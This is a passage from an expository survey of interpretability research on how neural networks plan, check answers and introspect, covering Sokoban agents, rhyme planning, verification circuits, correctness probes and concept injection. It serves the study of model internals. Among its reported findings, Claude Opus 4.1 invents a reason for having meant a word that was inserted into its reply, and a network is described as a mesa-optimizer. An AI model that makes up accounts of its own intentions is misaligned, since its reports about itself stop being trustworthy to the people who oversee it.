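The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it consists of examples. In one, the decoded plan first follows an attractive route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one that works. In another, the agent changes which box it plans to push to which target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating and revising its plans. The examples fit that interpretation but don't show what caused the changes.

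### How the network stores, extends and prunes its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of the network from the 2024 study in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each layer stores its activations in 32 grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels held parts of the plan. For example, a high value at one square of a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Some channels hold moves for later, so the network can plan for one box to move down through a square and another to move to the right through it afterward.

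When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds a plan from short pieces. It first activates squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Its weights then copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, so paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections let a path turn, which usually happens when it can't continue straight.

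Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. If a path runs into a dead end, the same weights that extended it carry the negative value back along it, which erases its last few steps. Another path can then replace it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To test the last step, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were active at first, and one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which made the paths more stable and helped the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

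This account covers more of the generate-and-check loop than the chess experiments do. The network holds alternative paths at the same time, and competition between them determines where the box goes. The 2024 study had found no sign of simultaneous plans in this network. The extension weights encode where a push would move a box, and the negative values rule out impossible moves, so together they form part of a simulator.

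Evaluation is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path's activation to an estimate of the path's value, because targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them. But the strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the pieces of the shorter route meet sooner, and the network suppresses the longer route before it is complete. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route.

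They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its internal objective differs harmlessly from the training reward by leaving out path length. Whether this matches Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis depends on how strictly we read it. The network generates paths, rejects those that fail and selects one that reaches a target. Unlike MuZero, it does not seem to score complete plans and compare the scores. It prefers short routes because of how fast paths grow, not because of a represented objective.

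## Testing a language model for words planned in advance

A Sokoban level has marked targets, so researchers know where a plan should end. A language model can continue a text in many ways, which makes it harder to know which future word to look for. Rhyming couplets narrow the search, because the last word of the first line limits the last word of the second. The model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, which researchers call improvisation, or it could choose the rhyme before it starts the line and write toward it.

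### Forward and backward planning

Decoding the coming rhyme can't settle which of these happens, because a later word can be predictable without any planning, as in the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later.
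2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If erasing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the first condition holds. The second condition probably doesn't hold, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

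To test for forward planning, researchers change the model's representation of a planned word before the model writes it, then check whether the word changes. A test for backward planning also requires the words in between to change in a way that suits the new ending, because any strong disturbance might change those words.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

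Single activations are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a transcoder, a second network that imitates the small networks inside the model's layers. A basic transcoder takes the activations h that enter one of these small networks, turns them into a much longer list of numbers z, and uses z to estimate what the small network will output:

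z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

The numbers in z are called features. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that the estimate is accurate and nearly all the features are zero at any moment. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and each could contribute to later layers as well as its own.

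The researchers then replaced the small networks with the transcoder, added back whatever it had failed to reproduce, and kept the model's attention as it was in the original run. In this simplified copy, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. They could therefore trace back from the output "rabbit" to the features that had raised its probability.

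Some of the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the second line.

### Suppressing and injecting a planned word

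The simplified copy can differ from the model, so the researchers tested the idea in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and the last word of the second line was affected only when they intervened at the line break before it, so the model was planning that word in advance.

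To test whether the model planned backward from a chosen word, the researchers traced what led it to write "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features had activated comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit".

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new ending rhymes with "light", but both lines lead naturally to their last word. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so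 the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

Injecting a feature strongly enough to override the rhyme shows what the feature can do at that strength. Suppressing a feature that is already active is a better test of what the model does by itself, but researchers must first find one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. The experiment is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some rhymes, but it doesn't measure how often.

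### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. Hanna and Ameisen studied five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" over "a" only if it already has some information about the noun.

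The test contained 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 called for "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured accuracy on "a" and "an" separately. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

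The researchers then looked for features that were active just before the article and represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its choices, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. These changes had little effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and the models use the noun mainly to switch to "an".

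One simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often go together. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including ones that favour a particular article.

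Alternatively, the model might store "an accountant" as a single unit. This can't easily explain the results of a second task, in which the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit, yet the larger models chose the right verb and had features for the number that came next. Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful.

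These experiments meet both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word ahead and has to change only one word.

### Rhymes that arrive late in the line

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, multiplying those for the original sound by −3 and those for a different sound by 7. After this change, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

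To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the line the model wrote under this change and from its original line. The model then completed both lines while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the wording of the line written under the change did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than that of the original line, which was written for a different rhyme.

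The features suggest that this is because the model writes the start of the second line with little planning. Features that respond to the approaching end of a line then direct its attention back to the end of the first line. This brings the rhyming sound forward, and the model produces a word that fits.

There were a few exceptions. In the larger models, a feature for "night" sometimes became active early enough to shape the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple children's stories, the larger models more often wrote whole phrases that led to the corresponding word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers activated them.

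### The last word or the line break

What the test shows depends on where researchers change the model's activations. The last word of the first line is part of the prompt, and its sound determines which words will rhyme. Changing the activations there should therefore change the rhyme even if the model improvises, just as replacing the word would. If changing them at the line break has the same effect, the model must have carried information about the rhyme to that point and must use it from there.

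Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, compared 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using a transcoder. They collected first lines for ten rhyming sounds and computed a steering vector for each change of rhyme:

v = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

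This agrees with the patching experiments of Ma and Rui, described earlier, in which only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme at the line break. Their probes improved steadily with size. In Gemma-3, a probe did better at the line break than at the next token by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. But the models' use of this information did not grow steadily in the table, which shows how often patching gave the second line the other poem's rhyme.

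| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In ten smaller models, patching at the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. The percentages come from only five pairs of poems, with 20 samples each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large to be due to chance. In the other models, attention may collect the rhyme at the line break without any later step using it.

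In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. When they patched only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Patching all the activations at the line break, at the best single layer, raised this to 63%.

### A claim of planning in every model

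Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in the models they tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. To test for backward planning, they took each second line without the first, removed its last word and had the model complete it. Without the first line, any tendency towards the right sound had to come from the rest of the second line. Every model produced the right sound more often than chance, and steering towards a different rhyme had a similar effect.

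This differs from Hanna and Ameisen's result, possibly because they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line. That could hide a small contribution from the line itself, which Maar and colleagues' test would detect. But their test could also detect something weaker than planning. Many lines that rhyme with "night" are about darkness or light, so a steering vector averaged from them may represent their subject as well as their sound. A line about darkness will often end in "night" even if the model did not plan it.

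Their most specific evidence comes from Gemma2 9B, which followed a first line ending in "brick" by writing that a house had stood for years, "enduring every trick". Steering it towards words that rhyme with "pain" changed the ending to "sun and rain", so the model had to write "sun" in preparation for "rain". The researchers then left the model unsteered but gave two of its attention heads the outputs they would have had under steering. In four such examples, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift towards the new wording. Most of the influence came near the end of the line, so this too may be a plan for a short phrase.

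Maar and colleagues also steered the models' answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart". The proportions of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Requiring only a shift is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's requirement, because a model can shift slightly towards "an" and still choose "a" nearly every time. A vector averaged from questions about eyes might also favour "an" directly, a possibility Hanna and Ameisen tested by holding the other features fixed.

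### Small models that improvise

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that represented a later word and passed a causal test. Suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change something between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature passed, and the ones for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where features for its sound combined with others for compulsion, such as "had to".

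The same model sometimes did plan when it wrote code. When it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, it began with the list's name because it was about to sort the list. Suppressing a feature for "sort" made the model begin differently, and it never sorted the digits. It improvised on other tasks, and sometimes on successive tokens of the same task. Failing to find planning in a model's couplets therefore doesn't rule out planning in other kinds of text.

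In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a more extensive test on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word "around". A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

The injection raised the number of lines that ended with the injected rhyme from 21 to 38, but many of these lines had "around" near the start and repeated it or rhymed with it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the final word, the number fell from 20 without the injection to 4 with it.

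Jacopin also patched the line break without using any features. He took two poems that were identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line, and copied all the activations at the line break from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line, and used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference small enough to be chance. Without patching, the model rhymed with the third line only 28% of the time, which limited the possible size of the effect, but the test could have detected a change in about 1.4% of lines. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained information about the last word that the model did not use for the rhyme.

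### Why the results differ

Size explains part of the disagreement. Within the Qwen-3 family, success at choosing "an" rose steadily with model size, and the models in which Jacopin found no plan were all small. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the rhyme at the line break and the smaller Gemma2 9B does. Training probably also matters. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and Jacopin tested only base models.

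The method of finding features also affects the result. Lindsey and colleagues started from a word the model had written and traced its causes, which can lead to a feature that was active many words earlier. Jacopin had no tracing tool for his transcoders, so he searched for features that raise the probability of rhyming words. Such features tend to make the model write the word immediately, as happened with "around". His search could have missed a plan stored in another form. The patching experiment avoids this problem, but he ran it on only one model.

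The size of the effect depends on which feature is injected, even among features found in the same way. In one Qwen model, injecting one feature multiplied the target word's probability by 3.5, while injecting another multiplied it by 33,860. The larger increase still brought the probability to only 0.9%, so even a very large relative increase can almost never change the text.

Researchers define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme at the last word of the first line as a plan, so almost any model that rhymes counts as planning ahead. Ma and Rui look for a representation that the model uses from the line break. Nainani and colleagues are stricter still and require a specific future word, because a model that represents the sound "-ight" has narrowed its choices but has not yet generated "light" or "night" as a candidate.

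By the strictest of these standards, Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model here that shows good evidence of choosing specific rhyming words before it starts a line. Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme forward and uses it, but patching changed the rhyme sound and did not identify any planned words. The evidence suggests that the other open models look back for the rhyme when they need it, and sometimes prepare a short phrase in advance. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may plan more.

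### Two candidates without a comparison

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break are the closest thing in these experiments to a set of candidates. They represent possible endings that the model has not yet written, and changing them changes the line. Part of the network therefore works as a generator. But a generator can activate two words at once without any part of the network predicting what each would lead to or scoring the results.

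Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", which is enough to activate them, and "carrot" may strengthen "rabbit" because the two often occur together. The stronger feature could then determine the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" would then make the line end in "habit", as Lindsey and colleagues observed, even if the model had never compared a line about a rabbit with a line about a habit. Backward planning doesn't require a comparison either, since a single chosen word can shape the words before it.

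The chess network Leela partially simulates future moves, but the rhyme experiments have found nothing similar in a language model. An equivalent would be for the model to represent, before it settles on "rabbit", how the line would read if it ended in "habit".

A more direct test would separate association from evaluation. Researchers could keep the carrot in the first line but instruct the model not to mention animals. Association would still favour "rabbit", while the instruction would favour "habit". Choosing "habit" would not be enough to show that the model had evaluated the endings, because the instruction might have suppressed every animal word. Researchers would also have to find a signal for how well each ending meets the instruction. Swapping the signals for the two endings should then make the model choose "rabbit" instead.

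## Finding the internal signals that an answer is right or wrong

A signal inside the model that tracks how well a candidate answer meets its objective would be a verifier. Researchers mostly look for one using answers that are clearly right or wrong, such as sums, rather than couplets, where readers may disagree about which ending is better. They train probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, then use causal interventions to test whether the model's verdict depends on the signal.

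### A model that marks its own attempts

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, worked through the clearest case so far. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, using the same kinds of reward as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reasoning traces came to follow a fixed pattern, in which it wrote one attempt after another and marked each as working or not. When it had to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it wrote these attempts:

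| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The first result is wrong, because 40 − 14 − 20 is 6. The verdict is still right, since neither 6 nor the result the model wrote is 28. The model seems to compare its written result with the target without redoing the arithmetic.

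The fixed pattern let the researchers examine the activations just before each verdict. In most layers, a probe predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the attempt had reached the target. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could also make the model approve a wrong attempt or reject a right one.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of this signal. The small network in each layer outputs a sum of thousands of fixed vectors, each weighted by how active it is. They picked the 50 vectors in each layer that were closest in direction to the probe's "works" direction. Many of these correspond to words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly". Setting them to zero made the model less certain that a correct attempt worked, but the model usually still approved the attempt.

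Attention heads had a much larger effect. Because the prompt contains the target, the researchers expected some heads to attend to it from the result of each attempt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave the target at least 10% of their attention when an attempt was right. Nearly all of these are in the first 22 of the 36 layers, while most of the "success" vectors are in the second half. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors, then disabled them one by one until verification failed.

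In a test on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and approved, disabling three attention heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make it almost always reject its right attempts and keep trying. Most of the success vectors became inactive. The heads therefore seem to respond when the written result matches the target, and to activate the vectors that make the model write "this works". Without that signal, the model writes "not". The test covered only puzzles the model had solved, so it can't show whether the heads also help to reject wrong attempts.

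Counterintuitively, the model failed to approve its right answers more often when both the success and failure vectors were disabled than when only the success vectors were. This is because an inactive unit in this network has a slightly negative value instead of zero, which reverses its vector. Inactive failure vectors therefore push the model slightly towards approval, and disabling them removes that push.

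This reasoning trace shows a complete loop, in which the model writes candidates, checks each one against an objective, and stops or continues depending on the result. But this is an easy case, because the model only has to compare two numbers that are both in the text. The prompt for an ordinary mathematics problem does not contain the answer, so the model would have to judge its answer from what it learned in training or by working the problem out again.

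Lee and colleagues say they found a critical component of the circuit, not all of it. Ranking the heads in other ways led to other small sets that also stopped verification when disabled. In the original Qwen model, before training on Countdown, disabling the 33 heads had about as much effect, but disabling the three heads had less, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. A more general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was harder to disrupt. With 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually rejected a right attempt at first but then corrected itself, for example: "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

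### Matching digits instead of checking the sum

A check that compares two written numbers will miss a mistake that appears in both. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found this weakness in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They took solved word problems that add two single-digit numbers, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed one or both of the 13s to 16 and asked the models whether the solution was valid.

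All four models could work out every sum correctly. To judge a case correctly, a model had to reject the faulty solution and accept the correct version of it. When only one of the two numbers was wrong, three models judged between 86% and 99% of cases correctly, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B about 60%. When the same wrong number appeared twice, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of cases correctly, because it usually accepted the faulty solution. The other models also had great difficulty.

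The researchers traced the verdicts to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These heads attend strongly from the second number to the first when the digits match. The two 16s in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" match, as do the two numbers in the correct solution, so the heads respond the same way to both.

To confirm this, the researchers ran the model on a solution with the repeated error and patched in the activations of six consistency heads from a solution where only the sum was wrong. This was enough to control whether the model detected the error. The patch supplied the information that the digits disagreed, so the result confirms what the heads do but doesn't show that the model could find the repeated error by itself.

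A second experiment comes closer to explaining the failure. A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Each forward pass goes through the layers in order, so the comparison can't use a sum the model hasn't finished computing.

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore moved the information to an earlier layer. All the sums were between 10 and 18, so the first digit was always 1 and any mistake was in the second. Qwen reads one digit at a time. After it reads the 1 in "5 + 8 = 16", its higher layers are predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The researchers took the layer 22 activations at the 1 and added them to layer 1 at the incorrect 6. This would let the middle layers compare the prediction with the 6.

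Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, apparently in percentage points, and accuracy when only the sum was wrong did not fall much. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had therefore computed what it needed to catch the mistake, but too late in the forward pass for its check to use. Writing the sum out again before judging would also make the result available from the first layer, because the model reads its own text. This may be one reason the models Song and colleagues studied could usefully judge mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first.

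These were small models adding single digits, and the method for finding the circuits is approximate and can miss components. Larger models may compute such sums earlier or check them in another way.

### Reading correctness from a reasoning trace

On longer problems, a model may propose several answers before settling on one, and the right answer is not in the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe could identify which of these intermediate answers were right. They split traces from six reasoning models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", so that each piece contained one answer. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained probes to predict these marks from the activations at the end of each piece.

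The table gives the AUROC for one of these models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

| Problems used to train the probe | Tested on school mathematics | Tested on competition mathematics | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on one of the two kinds of mathematics worked well on the other, but probes were much less useful for logic puzzles, even when trained on them. Probes on larger models generally did better. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained to write long reasoning traces, did much worse than one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Training on such traces may strengthen the internal signal of whether an answer is right.

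Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be right before the model finished writing it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition mathematics, the probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 69% accurate halfway through, and its accuracy peaked at 79% near the end.

These percentages are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would score about as well as the best probe. The researchers gave wrong answers extra weight in training, so a probe can score below 77% and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here.

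The early signal might also reflect the problem's difficulty. If a problem is easy, the next answer will probably be right, and a probe could predict this even if the model had not evaluated that answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help separate the two explanations.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues next used the probe as an outside verifier. It scored each intermediate answer, and the software ended the trace as soon as a score passed a set threshold. They tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on about 500 competition problems.

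| When the software stops the trace | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88.6% | none |
| When the probe's score passes 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| When the probe's score passes 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The method that saved 24% also lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about two problems, although the researchers describe the saving as coming without a loss of performance. At equal accuracy, the saving was 19%. With a threshold of 0.80, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers that used a similar amount of text.

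Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models hold information about whether their answers are right but fail to use it. There is good evidence in mathematics that the models hold this information, but only indirect evidence that they fail to use it. The experiment shows that the model often keeps writing after a right answer that the probe could have identified. The model might still use the information for something else, such as choosing between two different answers at the end of the trace.

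R1-Distill-Llama-8B may also keep writing for reasons unrelated to checking. It learned from long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, so it may have learned to add more checks whether or not it needs them. Researchers could test the conclusion more directly by strengthening the signal at an intermediate answer and seeing whether the model stops sooner. Lee and colleagues changed their model's verdicts in much this way, but that model had learned to stop once it approved an attempt.

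### Confidence signals just after an answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes a causal test on factual questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, had it judge whether the answer was correct, and had it answer again.

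Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. By the formula used earlier, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy to about 82%. Letting the model answer again raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the changed answers became right. Most of its wrong answers remained because it had accepted them.

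Gemma was better at rejecting supplied wrong answers than its own. The researchers measured this with d′, which is 0 when a model's verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones and rises as the separation improves. It was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers, 2.57 when the supplied wrong answers were plausible and 5.08 when they had nothing to do with the question. A test with supplied errors can therefore make a self-check look much better than it is, as probably happened with GPT 5.4's judgments of basketball scores.

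To find what determines the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues looked only at the wrong answers and tried to predict which ones Gemma would reject. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). The model's stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe on the line break just after the answer reached 0.96. The request to judge the answer comes after that line break, and attention can only draw on earlier text, so Gemma must have computed much of its verdict before it processed the request.

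The researchers then tested whether the model uses this signal. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the representation of each answer with an average, which reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original activations only at the line break, in layer 30, d′ rose to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the lost ability.

The researchers tried the same thing at slightly later positions, where a probe could also read the signal, but this recovered nothing. Removing the activations at the line break alone also had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Removing that token's activations in layer 27 gave a d′ of 0.82, and removing both sets of activations lowered it to 0.31. The signal at the line break can therefore support error detection, but the model has another source of this information.

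The probe also weakly predicted which errors Gemma would fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.61, while Gemma's stated confidence was close to chance. The same probe method did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.77. Software could use a signal like this to determine when another attempt is worth making.

Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to recognising an answer after failing to recall it, which fits the distinction between recall and recognition in *The Future of Facts*. The signal is evidence of an internal verifier, but it arises only after the model has completed its answer, so it can change a verdict or a later revision but not the answer itself.

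### Disowning an inserted word

A model can also check whether an answer was its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models were shown a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. A random word, such as "bread", was then inserted as the model's reply (a prefill). When next asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically apologised and called the word an accident.

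The model could have reached this verdict by reworking what it would have said. Or it could have compared the word with what it had been preparing to say, much as a brain may compare the sound of its own voice with a prediction based on an efference copy. To test this, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern of activations for a chosen concept. The pattern for "bread" was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus its average activations for other words.

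Lindsey injected this pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also tested injecting an unrelated concept. Injecting "bread" after the reply, during the question about whether it was an accident, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on activations from before the word appeared.

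This supports the idea that the model compares its output with an earlier intention. Another possible explanation is that injecting "bread" into the sentence made the sentence seem related to bread, so the word looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection had not replaced it. But a model might copy the sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread.

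Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the nine Claude models in the study, though many others showed it to some degree. Like Gemma's confidence signal, this check happens after the output. It also tests a word's origin rather than its quality, so a model could recognise a wrong answer as its own without noticing that it was wrong.

### Noticing something unusual without naming it

Lindsey also told models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

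According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the standard versions of the models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make "yes" more common, so the injections were not simply making the model agree. The model also reported detecting random patterns in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were injected at a higher strength, and the words it claimed to notice followed no clear pattern.

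Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how this works in models whose internals outside researchers can examine. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent check. At a moderate injection strength, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.8% of trials. It also named the right concept in 4.6% of all trials, which is less than half of those where it reported an injection.

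Detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of the network. Naming mainly requires later layers to turn the injected pattern into a word. Detecting the injection requires the model to detect a mismatch between its activations and the context. Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features make the model answer "no" by default. "Evidence carrier" features respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a shared set of gates.

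A simpler explanation is that some concepts happen to push the activations in a direction that means "yes". To test this, the researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model detected fairly often. They injected A's pattern minus B's, then B's minus A's. A single "yes" direction could explain detecting only one of the two, but the model detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. The concepts it detected most easily did tend to lie in one direction, so the simpler explanation may still account for part of the effect.

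The model can detect more than it normally reports. Training teaches models to refuse some requests, and the researchers suspected that it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector improved detection by 75% on concepts not used in that training, without increasing false reports.

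Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma claimed to notice something in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. The researchers used saved versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to find when the ability to detect injections appears. It was absent after the model had learned to imitate good responses, and appeared after training that compared preferred responses with rejected ones. When the researchers repeated this stage with the preferences shuffled, the difference between the rates of detection and false reports was only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 14.4 without shuffling. None of this training involved injected concepts, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suggests that it may respond to activations that are unusual for the context, but what purpose this served in training is unknown. Such a mechanism might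 catch a slip that looks out of place, but not a common misconception, which would look normal.

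## Comparing language models with the accounts of the brain

Gemma's confidence signal resembles the monitors that psychologists have proposed for speech, because both respond to an answer and can lead to a correction. The table compares each part of the loop.

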